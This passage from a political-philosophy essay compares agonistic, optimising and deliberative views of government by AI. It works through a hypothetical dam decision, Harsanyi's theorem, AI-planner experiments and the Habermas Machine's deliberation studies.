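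The objective function is closer to what Laclau and Mouffe call the logic of difference than to a chain of equivalence. Its sum makes unlike things interchangeable, as a chain does, but a sum needs a common measure, and Laclau and Mouffe say that the links in a chain have no such positive content in common. In their example of a colony, differences of dress, language, skin colour and custom become equivalent because each marks the colonisers off from the colonised. Under the logic of difference, a government gives every demand its own place in one system. Their example is the British prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, who hoped to turn two hostile nations of rich and poor into "one nation" by absorbing popular demands one at a time.

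We therefore have to look for the chain of equivalence in the politics around the dam. Households that want electricity, farmers who want water and builders who want work may form a coalition because the same opponents stand in their way. Once in charge, an AI administrator that answered every request separately would tend to keep rival coalitions from forming. Laclau describes something similar in the decline of Chartism, a British movement of the 1830s and 1840s for democratic reform. Drawing on the historian Gareth Stedman Jones, he argues that the movement broke up partly because the state began to pass more humane laws on housing, health and education, and so no longer looked like a single enemy, though families who got better housing may not have much regretted the change.

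A coalition also needs a name for what it wants, and the name has to suit people who want different things. Laclau calls such a word an **empty signifier**. In the essay that develops the idea, published in *Emancipations* (Laclau, 1996), his clearest example is "order". Where society has collapsed, people need some kind of order, and which kind they get becomes secondary. The word stands for what is missing, and rival forces compete to present their own programme as the way to supply it. Laclau adds in the later book that "market" worked like this in Eastern Europe for a short time after 1989, when it also stood for civil freedoms, an end to rule by bureaucrats and catching up with the West.

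According to Verso's *Against populist reason*, an essay critical of Laclau, a word is empty in this sense when it has no content fixed in advance. It can still have meaning. *User-Centered-Design as an Empty Signifier in the Context of Developing Digital Applications* (2025), which applies the idea to a popular phrase in software design, adds that an empty signifier suspends contradictions without resolving them. "Welfare" and "flourishing" can do the same in the case of the dam. City dwellers may hear a promise of electricity, farmers a promise of water, and the people by the river a promise that the government will leave them in peace.

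A computer cannot maximise an empty signifier such as "welfare". Somebody has to replace the word with a formula, which will suit some of the people who voted for the word better than others. Laclau uses "hegemonise" for this act of filling an empty signifier with particular content. The programmers who choose the market price are therefore making a political choice, even if they think of it as a technical detail, and the support people gave the word passes to their formula.

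Writing the formula down lets the river community read it and see what officials have taken "welfare" to mean. But it also removes the community's chance to change policy by winning an argument over what the word means. Laclau says that a group whose demand comes to stand for everyone's has won a dangerous victory, because the more causes attach themselves to the word, the less it belongs to the group that first promoted it. In a parliament, the river community might take up "welfare" itself and use it to argue against the dam. Under an AI administrator, it could win that argument in public, but nothing would change until somebody edited the formula.

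The process ends with sedimentation, a term Laclau and Mouffe take from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Sedimented categories hide the acts that first established them, and "reactivation" brings those acts back into view. For Laclau and Mouffe, reactivation also shows that the outcome could have been different. In *Democracy in a Multipolar World*, Mouffe (2009) applies this to society as a whole. She argues that the order people accept as natural, and the common sense that goes with it, are the sediment of earlier struggles.

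Twenty years after the dam, economists may train on the welfare scale and contractors may design their projects around it. Few of them will know that the figure of 5 began with an official's decision to consult the land registry. Some sedimentation of this kind is unavoidable and usually harmless, because nobody could run a government if all its units of measurement were constantly in dispute. It does harm when people who still lose out from an old decision can no longer tell that anybody made it.

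### Readings of AI as hegemonic

The management scholar Peter Bloom (2023) applies Laclau and Mouffe's theory directly to AI in *The Danger of Smart Ideologies*. He calls the use of AI to make existing ideological bias look like natural fact "smart hegemony". He thinks campaigns to remove racial and gender bias from algorithms are justified but don't go far enough, because they leave deeper assumptions unchallenged, above all the idea that people and societies should be as efficient as possible. For example, auditors of the dam system might correct every mistake in the land prices without asking whether a price can measure this loss.

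Bloom goes beyond Laclau and Mouffe in two ways. First, he ties smart hegemony closely to capitalism and calls the ideology behind AI "arguably inherently neoliberal". Laclau and Mouffe also describe neoliberalism as hegemonic, but in their theory no technology has a permanent politics. A socialist planning office could run the dam calculation as easily as a bank could. Second, Bloom proposes a "counter-hegemonic intelligence", machine learning that would identify the dominant ideas behind social decisions, such as a belief in competition and entrepreneurship. People would have to tell such a system what counts as ideology, so it would be another articulation rather than a neutral detector. It could still be useful to one side in a dispute, and the river community might well want a model that searched the government's calculations for hidden prices.

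*Propaganda is all you need* (2024) uses Marx and Gramsci to interpret the alignment of language models, the training that fits them to social norms. It describes the models as carrying the hegemonic ideology of the ruling class, because the companies that train them nearly always seek profit and protect their class interests. This restores the economic core that Laclau and Mouffe removed from the concept of hegemony. But one of the paper's examples fits Laclau and Mouffe's version better. It reports that models from the French company Mistral were slightly to the left of the GPT and Claude families, and attributes this to France's more left-wing politics. If profit-seeking companies in different countries produce models with different politics, class interest alone does not determine those politics.

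Garibay-Petersen and Lorimer (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, analysed statements by influential technology commentators and found that these credit AI with agency while hiding the part that people play in developing it. The commentators' economic assumptions support particular political interests, and their assumptions about time leave less room for democratic intervention. This suggests an addition to Laclau and Mouffe's account of categories whose origins people have forgotten. Someone who believes that government by AI is inevitable may treat a choice as natural before anybody has made it.

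### If every order is hegemonic

An obvious objection is that if every order is hegemonic, as Mouffe holds, then so are parliaments and ministries. A human minister who approves the dam has also weighed the city against the river, and may never have written the weights down. So it is true that the AI administrator is hegemonic, but that is no reason to prefer the minister.

A further difficulty is that *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* gives reorganising administrative functions according to criteria of efficiency or rationality as an example of something that is not hegemony. Such reorganisation involves articulation, but hegemony also requires opposing forces and an unstable frontier between them, with ideas and groups that either side might win over. Laclau and Mouffe add that if one side fixed everybody's place completely, there would be relations of "subordination or power", but no longer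 hegemony in the strict sense. They find very little room for hegemony in a medieval peasant community, where people repeat the same practices until an outside threat arrives.

Taken literally, this means that imposing the dam objective against the river community's resistance would be hegemonic, but pursuing the same objective in a country where nobody could contest it any longer would not be. "Hegemonic" is therefore a poor name for what worries Mouffe's followers, who should worry more about an AI administrator that ended hegemonic politics.

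Laclau doubts that any government could achieve this. A society that treated the welfare state as its final goal would try to meet each need separately and would recognise no internal enemy. In practice, he says, the welfare state's supporters encountered private greed and entrenched interests and began to name enemies. Margaret Thatcher expected the market to produce the same harmony, but she too came to denounce an enemy, the "parasites" of social security.

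*A home for the (death of) politics* makes a different criticism of Laclau's later work. It argues that he came to identify politics with populism and smooth institutional government with the death of politics, which conflicts with the concept of hegemony in the 1985 book. It holds that politics includes reproducing an order as well as challenging one. This seems right about the dam, because the city keeps what it won every year that the system continues to price fish at the market rate, whether or not anybody protests.

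A better answer to the objection is to accept that every order is hegemonic and ask how orders differ. In some, the exclusions are visible and the losers can replace the order, while in others neither is true. Laclau bases this distinction on a criticism of Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought that people fleeing chaos must accept whatever order the ruler imposes, so he equated order itself with the ruler's order. Laclau thinks modern democracy starts when people recognise the gap between the two and build it into their institutions. He writes that democracy is possible because the universal has "no necessary body and no necessary content", so different groups can compete to represent it for a time. An AI administrator with a permanent objective would likewise equate welfare with one formula for it.

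An AI administrator might be better than a minister at showing exclusions. Its designers can publish the weights, the prices and the decision that each alternative would have produced, and some designers want to expose power in this way. They cannot so easily publish what nobody thought to record. If nobody recorded that a river is sacred, a citizen who reads the formula will learn only that the river community's loss counts for 5 points.

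The law mostly determines whether the losers can replace the objective, as it did with New York's school places. But replacing the objective may not undo its results. If the river community wins a vote on the double weight ten years after the dam is built, the valley will still be under water. By then some of the community's children will have grown up in the city with cheap electricity, and a new survey will count them among the people who gain from the dam. If politics creates the interests it represents, as Laclau and Mouffe claim, a decision can produce the evidence that later seems to justify it. This can happen whether an AI or a human ministry decides to build the dam.

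This answer to the objection therefore succeeds only in part. It gives a standard for comparing governments, but the standard does not separate AI rule from human rule. An AI administrator whose objective came up for a real vote every year would meet it better than a legislature under a constitution that nobody could amend.

The standard also needs a justification that the theory of hegemony cannot provide alone. The abolition of slavery was the contingent result of a struggle, yet hardly anyone thinks it should be easy to reverse. Mouffe can appeal to liberty and equality for all, which her adversaries already share, but then the justification comes from those principles rather than from the fact that every order could have been otherwise.

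Politicians can treat political problems as merely technical without AI. In their 2001 preface, Laclau and Mouffe complained that supporters of the "third way", a centrist politics of the 1990s, did this when they claimed that left and right were obsolete. Government by AI differs in degree, because a human bureaucracy that applies the market price to the river has to work through many people. A surveyor may refuse to sign the report, a local official may bend the rule, and a clerk may ask why the burial ground has no entry. Each of them reopens the original decision a little, and a system that applies one formula in every office gives them no chance to do so unless its designers provide one. The same discretion lets officials take bribes and favour their relatives, which is one reason some people prefer the optimiser.

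## The case for an administrator that optimises a stated objective

Supporters of an optimising administrator start from how human governments behave. Every budget trades some people's welfare against other people's, usually at a rate nobody has written down. A minister who wants a job with the dam's builders can give the same speech as a colleague who has carefully weighed the river community's losses. In CCCB Lab's *Augmented Democracy*, the physicist César Hidalgo complains that the way politics works has barely changed in two hundred years. He thinks better tools for citizens could prevent much corruption and many "poorly designed or unnecessary projects".

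A written objective is also easier to inspect than a party's motives. Anyone with the formula and the data can change one weight, run the calculation again and see whether the dam still goes ahead. There is no comparable way to check whether ministers would have spared the valley if more swing voters had lived there.

The hardest question optimisers put to agonists is about preventable harm. Suppose a vaccination programme would save 400 lives a year, but two parties delay it for three years by fighting over who should run it. As a result, 1,200 people die, and anyone who values contest for its own sake should be able to say what was gained in return. This argument is strong where both sides agree on what counts as harm and are fighting over credit or contracts. It is much weaker in the case of the dam, where people disagree about the size of the harm. Contest also prevents some harm. The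 economist Amartya Sen has argued that functioning democracies avoid famines because governments that face elections and a free press cannot ignore hunger.

### Harsanyi's theorem

An optimiser has to explain why the objective should be a sum of people's utilities and not, say, the welfare of the worst-off person or the glory of the nation. The best-known answer is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think it may well be the greatest advance that ethics made in the twentieth century. It concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises as follows:

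1. The overall ranking of prospects, from better to worse, obeys expected utility theory. That is, one can score the outcomes so that a prospect ranks higher exactly when its average score, weighted by probability, is higher.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each individual obeys the same theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

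It follows that the overall ranking must match a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

where *u*₁ is the first person's utility, *a*₁ is a positive weight, and so on.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. An outcome scores 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Suppose an apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, and a strawberry is as good for Bob as a 50% chance of each. How good is it to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry?

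In one coin toss, Ann and Bob either both get the fruit just mentioned or both get coconuts. In another, either Ann gets her apple and Bob a coconut, or Bob gets his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person faces the same chances in both tosses, so by the third premise the tosses are equally good. The apple and strawberry together must therefore be worth as much as Ann's apple alone plus Bob's strawberry alone. If giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut scores *k*, then Ann's apple alone is worth 0.6*k* and, by the same reasoning, Bob's strawberry alone is worth 0.5(1 − *k*). The answer is their sum, which is 0.55 if *k* is 0.5 and 0.59 if *k* is 0.9.

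Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine *k*. The theorem establishes the form of the objective but not the weights, and Greaves accepts the criticism that it establishes only "weighted utilitarianism". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, according to which it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. That principle makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), the economist Kenneth Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless, while Harsanyi argued that they were meaningful.

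In the dam case, the theorem permits either equal weights or a double weight for the river community. It also shows that using the market price, which scores a loss of 40 points as 5, has the same effect as giving each member of that community one eighth of a city dweller's weight. Few governments would defend that weight in public, so here the theorem supports the claim that formulas expose hidden choices.

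Harsanyi's premises are more contestable than they look. The economist Peter Diamond objected to them on grounds of fairness. If a government must flood one of two identical villages, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply picking one, but Harsanyi's premises imply that the coin toss is no better. Sen pointed out that the utilities in the theorem measure people's attitudes to gambles and may not match their well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a higher total utility than one with 10 and one with none, so maximising the sum of utilities favours the worse off.

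The most serious problem for politics is that people disagree about facts as well as values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the use of the theorem to justify combining everyone's preferences in an AI system, notes that the theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), the theorem fails when people use their own subjective probabilities. Suppose city dwellers want the dam because they expect wet years and plenty of electricity, while farmers want it because they expect drought. They agree on the dam, but they cannot both be right about the weather, and it is unclear why their agreement should count. A government could substitute its own forecasts, but it would then sometimes override what everybody prefers. *On the stability of utilitarian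 aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the unanimity premise lead to only small departures from a weighted sum, but this does not solve the problem for a country divided over the facts.

### Software delegates

In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo proposes avoiding a single central calculation by giving every citizen a software delegate, which he calls a digital twin. The twin would learn a citizen's views from questionnaires, her corrections and data such as her reading habits, and then predict how she would vote on each bill. She would choose its algorithm from an open marketplace and could change it at any time. Hidalgo argues that direct democracy lacks time and attention rather than means of communication. Madrid let residents decide on about €30 million of public investment, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. He does not want to replace existing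 democracy, and he recommends unofficial trials with non-binding results.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested part of the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Language models trained on data from half of the volunteers then predicted the choices of the other half from their age, politics and other personal details. The predictions were right roughly 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were usually more accurate than a rule that assumed people always side with their own camp's candidate, which supports Hidalgo's complaint that parties force voters to accept policies in bundles.

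These models are several generations old, so accuracy will have improved, but the average also hid the fact that they predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than people without degrees. A delegate that relies on such details represents a type of person, and is most likely to be wrong about somebody who breaks with her type. The mother who moves from the camp for family choice to the camp for social mix would have to notice that her delegate was still voting with her old allies.

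*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates take part in discussions for their users, who can edit or withdraw anything said on their behalf. Opinions that delegates produced on their own were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. In the worst case, 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. If the difference holds up, delegates would tend to reduce the differences that an agonist wants politics to express, without anyone deciding that they should.

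Whether people want such delegates depends heavily on what they are asked. When Hidalgo presented the idea in 2018, the conference organiser TED posted a short summary and a poll on Twitter, in which 47% were in favour and 53% against. Hidalgo reports that many respondents thought the proposed system would choose politicians for them, and that TED's followers lean towards technology, so we can learn little from the poll about the wider public. To get useful answers, pollsters would have to specify whether the AI advises, decides cases, makes policy or sets the aims, because someone could easily welcome an AI that advises but dread one that sets the aims.

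### Experiments with AI planners

Other researchers have tested AI-designed rules on people playing a game or on simulated populations. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of the second approach. It describes a small simulated economy in which AI agents gather materials, trade and build houses, each trying to earn as much as it can after tax for as little labour as possible. An AI planner sets the income tax rates and shares the revenue equally among the agents. The agents and the planner all use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. As they adapt to each other, the agents discover ways to avoid tax and the planner learns to set rates that account for this.

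In a very simple economy, the planner's tax rates nearly matched those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal there. In a more complex economy with four agents, the planner beat the Saez formula by 8% on average utility weighted towards the poor, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the project, had reported a 16% gain on the second measure. It also reported 47% more equality than in an economy without taxes, but 11% lower productivity.

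The researchers chose both measures. They describe designing policy as hard "even when the policy objectives can be agreed upon", so their method starts once objectives are agreed, when Mouffe thinks politics is still going on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people behaving only in ways the model includes. The simulated agents could not emigrate or vote the planner out. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the results to any real economy.

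In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) made popularity the objective so that they didn't have to choose a measure of welfare. In their game, four players receive coins, with one often getting more than the rest, and decide over ten rounds how many to pay into a common fund. The fund grows by 60% before a rule divides it among them. An AI learned to design a rule that would win the votes of simulated players trained to imitate people. Then 2,508 real people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

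The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares and 60.8% against returns in proportion to each player's contribution. It won 54.5% against its closest rival, which paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, but it did not beat that rival when the starting coins were most unequal. The AI's rule favoured players who had started with less, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of what they had.

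This is good evidence that an optimiser can find a popular compromise that belongs to no existing camp, but weaker evidence about politics. Koster and colleagues call majority voting an "age-old technology for arbitrating among conflicting views", which is close to the aggregative model's account of it. Their players could choose between two rules but could not propose a third or campaign for one. Only a bonus payment was at stake, whereas political disputes can affect people's homes or faith. Even so, 45.5% of voters preferred the most popular rule's closest rival.

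The follow-ups have gone back to maximising welfare. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had an AI hand out resources from a shared pool that players could replenish or let run dry. It produced about 150% more surplus than the best simple rule they compared it with, and less inequality. The researchers deliberately studied players who could not talk, vote or make agreements. The result therefore shows how well a planner can do where there is no politics, but not whether it does better than people who can organise politically.

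These experiments also qualify the claim about inspection. The rule from 2022 took no account of earlier rounds, so its designers could draw it as a simple chart. The planner from 2025 had a memory and was harder to interpret. Its designers had to study its behaviour and write a simpler rule that imitated it, which players preferred. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) likewise trains a planner and extracts explicit rules from it, because a learned policy can perform well and still be difficult to interpret. Even if a government published its objective in full, citizens could still be unable to tell why the system had chosen a particular plan. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review similar work on auctions and taxes in *Deep mechanism design*.

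### A system that is unsure of its objective

An agonist can grant all these results and still object that somebody chose the objective. The best reply is that the system does not have to be certain of the objective. Designers can give the system several objectives, each with a credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1), and have it choose the plan with the highest expected score. AI researchers call the broader aim of serving people whose values differ "pluralistic alignment".

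Take the dam again, with credences of 0.5 in equal weights, 0.3 in the double weight and 0.2 in the market price. The expected score for building is

0.5 × 2.6 + 0.3 × (−1.4) + 0.2 × 6.1 = +2.1

and since doing nothing scores 0, the system builds.

The river community may see little benefit in this, but uncertainty can help the community when there are more plans to choose from. Suppose a smaller dam would bring half the electricity and irrigation and do a quarter of the damage.

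| Objective | Credence | Full dam | Smaller dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | +2.60 | +2.30 |
| Double weight on the river community's loss | 0.3 | −1.40 | +1.30 |
| Loss at market price | 0.2 | +6.10 | +3.18 |
| Expected score | | +2.10 | +2.18 |

The smaller dam now wins narrowly, even though the full dam scores higher on two of the three objectives and would probably win a referendum in a country where 60% of people live in the city. A view with a credence of only 0.3 prevails because the stakes under it are so high. Ordinary majority politics often treats minorities worse than this, which agonists have to take seriously.

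The calculation assumes, however, that a point on one scale is worth the same as a point on another. This matters even though all three objectives score the city's gain at 6.0, because an engineer could halve everybody else's weight instead of doubling the river community's. The new objective would rank every plan as the old one did, but its scores would be half as large. The expected scores would become +2.31 for the full dam and +1.98 for the smaller one, so the system would flood the whole valley. No fact about the river or the people could determine which version the engineer should use. And someone who thinks the river is sacred has no scale to put into the table.

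The credences matter just as much. With the original scales, lowering the credence in double weight from 0.30 to 0.25 and raising the credence in equal weights to 0.55 also makes the full dam the choice again, by 2.30 to 2.23. A shift of five percentage points therefore determines what happens to three quarters of the homes in the valley. Nobody can check a 30% credence that a loss deserves double weight in the way a forecaster can check her record of rain predictions against the weather.

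The dispute has therefore moved to who sets the credences. If philosophers set them, voters will ask who appointed the philosophers. If an opinion survey sets them, the camps will fight over its wording, and the credences will in effect be votes. LaCroix (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI in general in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He argues that the real question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and that institutions must keep answering it because engineers cannot settle it by design.

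Optimisers can reply that moving the dispute is an improvement, because people arguing over whether a credence should be 0.25 or 0.30 can see what divides them and could settle on 0.28. This is true for people who already accept the table. But a campaign to raise a credence by five points probably can't fill a public square the way a campaign to save the valley can, so moving the dispute may favour people who are comfortable with numbers.

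### What defenders may concede

Some researchers who like these tools would not let them decide anything. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) hold that there is no pre-existing collective will to measure, only more or less reasonable representations of one. They would use AI summaries of public opinion as guidance, never to make binding decisions. Gudiño-Rosero worries that people who trust their delegates will stop trying to understand what they are voting for, and suggests building models of elected representatives that mainly support human decisions.

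A defender who wants the system to do more than advise can still propose elections over its objective. Parties would campaign on the weights and credences, and the system would govern by the winner's until the next vote. This would restore an open fight between adversaries while still letting the system make policy. But the system could not pursue any objective efficiently if it had to allow for a new one every four years. A later vote also cannot undo some decisions, such as flooding a valley, so defenders might add that irreversible plans need support from more than one election.

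An expiry date would make it harder to forget that the objective had been chosen over others. Hidalgo asks whether the preferences people give their delegates should expire, and a law could likewise make the objective lapse after perhaps five years unless voters renewed it. Its supporters would then have to defend it again, whereas without an expiry date its opponents would have to find out for themselves that anyone had ever chosen it. The law would also have to say what happens if no majority agrees on a successor. If the old objective continued, the expiry date would have no effect, and if the system stopped, a minority could hold up every public service to get its way.

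Finally, defenders can accept a right to switch the system off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a machine uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, since their decision is evidence that it was about to do something wrong. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain, so the right should not depend on the machine's calculations. Who holds the switch would also matter. If using it took a national majority, the river community, with a tenth of the population, could stop one dam only by persuading four times its own number to join it in giving up everything else the system did for them.

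## The deliberative case for reasoned agreement, with AI as mediator

Deliberative democrats would object to an optimising administrator even if voters could switch it off and it never made a mistake, because it would still decide without the discussion they believe gives a decision its authority.

Deliberative democrats do not object to formulas as such. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rule for allocating donor kidneys. In the early 2000s the rule took account of how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older patients and neglected medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables. Patients, doctors and advocates had argued over the trade-offs, as deliberative democrats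 want, but the process took 20 years. Tessler's team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, hopes that AI can speed up such discussions by mediating between people and leaving the decision to them.

### What Habermas means by consensus

Mouffe mainly objects that Habermas aims at a rational consensus that cannot exist. But Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022). Habermas asks for an orientation towards agreement, which is a rule about how to argue. For example, a parent who argues about school places must be open to being convinced. If she only wants to impose her position, she is engaged in what Habermas calls strategic action. Even after a good discussion, the result is only presumed to be reasonable, and anyone may reopen the discussion.

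When discussion ends without agreement, people can bargain or vote. Habermas requires the terms of a bargain to be fair to the weaker side. Each party can accept a compromise for its own reasons, whereas what he calls a consensus requires reasons that convince everybody. In *Between Facts and Norms*, he treats a majority decision as a pause in a continuing argument. The outvoted accept it because they may still persuade enough people to reverse it.

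This makes the outvoted closely resemble Mouffe's adversaries. Knops would therefore treat agonism as part of deliberation, as a theory of the moment when differences emerge within a longer movement from more partial to less partial agreement. The two theories still explain the losers' patience differently. For Habermas, the losers think a better argument could win people over, while for Mouffe they expect that to take something closer to a conversion.

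*Social Interaction Between Habermas and Mouffe* finds that Habermas also replied to Mouffe's agonistic criticism in his last book on the public sphere, and the 2022 essay contains his central point. People argue by contradicting each other, and they do so more fiercely when each believes she is right. The search for correct answers therefore produces conflict, but it also gives conflict a purpose, because a dispute can improve what people believe. If nobody could be mistaken about the right value of *w*, the parents in New York could announce their positions but would have nothing to argue about.

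Habermas had warned since the 1960s that denying this leads back to Schmitt. The sociologist Max Weber held that science can tell people how to reach their ends but cannot choose between ultimate values. At a conference on Weber in Heidelberg in 1964, Habermas called Schmitt a "legitimate pupil" of Weber's. If no reason counts for or against an end, a political decision rests only on the will of whoever makes it. Schmitt drew that conclusion and gave the decision to the state.

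The warning is fair against anyone who thinks that reasons have no bearing on ends. Mouffe does not go that far, since she leaves some room for reasons and insists on liberty and equality for all, which Schmitt did not. Reasons might rule out many admission rules without singling one out. But the more she relies on conversion, the less she can say to parents on the losing side who ask why they should put up with the result, whereas Habermas at least has an answer for them.

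Habermas rejected rule by experts for a related reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists his opposition to both "decisionism" and technocracy among the enduring themes of his early work. Under decisionism, leaders pick the ends without having to justify them, and experts find the means. Under technocracy, the experts' findings leave the leaders nothing to choose. Government by AI would be decisionist if a mayor fixed *w* by decree and had a system maximise *S*, and technocratic if the mayor let the system choose *w*.

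Habermas wanted citizens and experts to revise ends and means together, in public. The father who thinks *w* should be 0.7 might lower his figure after hearing what family choice has done to a child across the city, or he might persuade that child's parents to raise theirs. An optimiser that has already recorded both preferences gives the two families no reason to discuss them.

### How the Habermas Machine works

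Such discussion is hard to extend to a whole country. Tessler's team takes up a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that equality, mass participation and real deliberation conflict with one another. An election counts everyone equally but requires little thought, while a citizens' assembly chosen by lot gives its members time to think but leaves out nearly everyone else.

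Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built and tested a system meant to ease the problem. They named it the Habermas Machine, and it works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate "group statements" based on these opinions.
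3. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements, which the participants then rank themselves.
5. Each participant privately criticises the statement that came top. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, the group ranks those too, and everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

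The participants never talk to one another. Mediators call this method caucus mediation. The mediator meets each side privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

The election's counting rule can change which statement wins. Suppose five parents discuss school places and the model writes three statements. One supports family choice, another supports social mix, and the third holds that every child should have a fair chance of a good school near home. Two parents put choice first and mix last, two put mix first and choice last, and the fifth puts the "fair chance" statement first. If the system counted only first places, choice and mix would tie. But three of the five prefer "fair chance" to choice, and three prefer it to mix. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which always picks a statement that beats each of the others head to head if there is one, so "fair chance"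 wins with a single first place. The method also prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

The mediator is therefore an optimiser too, but it maximises approval of a text. Of the four grades of AI government, it is closest to the adviser, though it has less influence than most advisers because it proposes wording for a group's opinion rather than proposing policy.

### What the experiment found

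The study involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, including those who helped train the machine. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received training, and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

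Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the amateurs' statements, but found no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. So the machine was modestly better than amateurs at drafting, in a comparison that left out the round of criticism. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised after criticism to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Another test showed that the criticisms themselves, and not just the extra effort, made the difference.

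Groups also became less divided. The team measured this by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and one split three to two scores 20. After mediation, the score rose by about 8 points on average. When one person in a group of five moves to the majority side, the score rises by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to roughly one such move in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

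A control group of 372 people read one another's opinions without mediation, and their scores did not change. This counts against the view that people converge just by reading each other's reasons, although the readers could not reply, so they were hardly having a discussion. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator had written the better statement, which suggests that mediation caused the convergence and AI mainly made the mediation quicker.

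The treatment of minorities is harder to judge. The team used software to place texts on a scale from disagreement to agreement with a proposal. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms, so minorities gained influence over the wording. But majorities on balance gained supporters, growing in 29% to 32% of discussions, while minorities grew in only 20% to 26%.

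Finally, the team ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
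| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is good for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. Nobody changed their position on Brexit, the listed issue most tied to people's political identities.

These results come from small groups in one country, discussing questions that the team had screened to avoid offensive exchanges. The system does not check facts, and the assembly heard no experts. Nothing depended on the outcome. In its 2026 paper, the team asks whether people would still argue in good faith if something did, since they might learn to misstate their opinions to shift the group statement toward their real views.

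### Objections from within Habermas's theory

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Habermas Machine draws on Habermas's own theory. Palomo Hernández objects that participants write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and never have to answer each other. When they change their minds, they are responding to a text that an algorithm predicts they will accept, not to persuasion by a fellow citizen. Low and colleagues' website, where AI delegates can write the opinions as well, is even further from what Habermas had in mind.

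Palomo Hernández also thinks the design breaks two of Habermas's conditions for a democratic public sphere: everything must be open to challenge, including the procedure, and every outcome must remain open to revision. The participants could not challenge the machine's procedure, and he argues that the design treats the machine's final statement as the end of the matter. He is right about the procedure in the experiment, but his objection about finality is weaker, because the researchers present the statements as material for later decisions and nothing in the software stops a group from starting again.

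Palomo Hernández also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian. That fits the 2022 version, which looked for the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, but the 2024 version combines rankings instead. The team explains in its later paper that adding up strengths of preference assumes they can be compared between people, and that it rewards people who exaggerate. His underlying complaint still applies, because deliberation is supposed to give people a chance to ask what they ought to want, and a machine that predicts rankings starts from what they already want.

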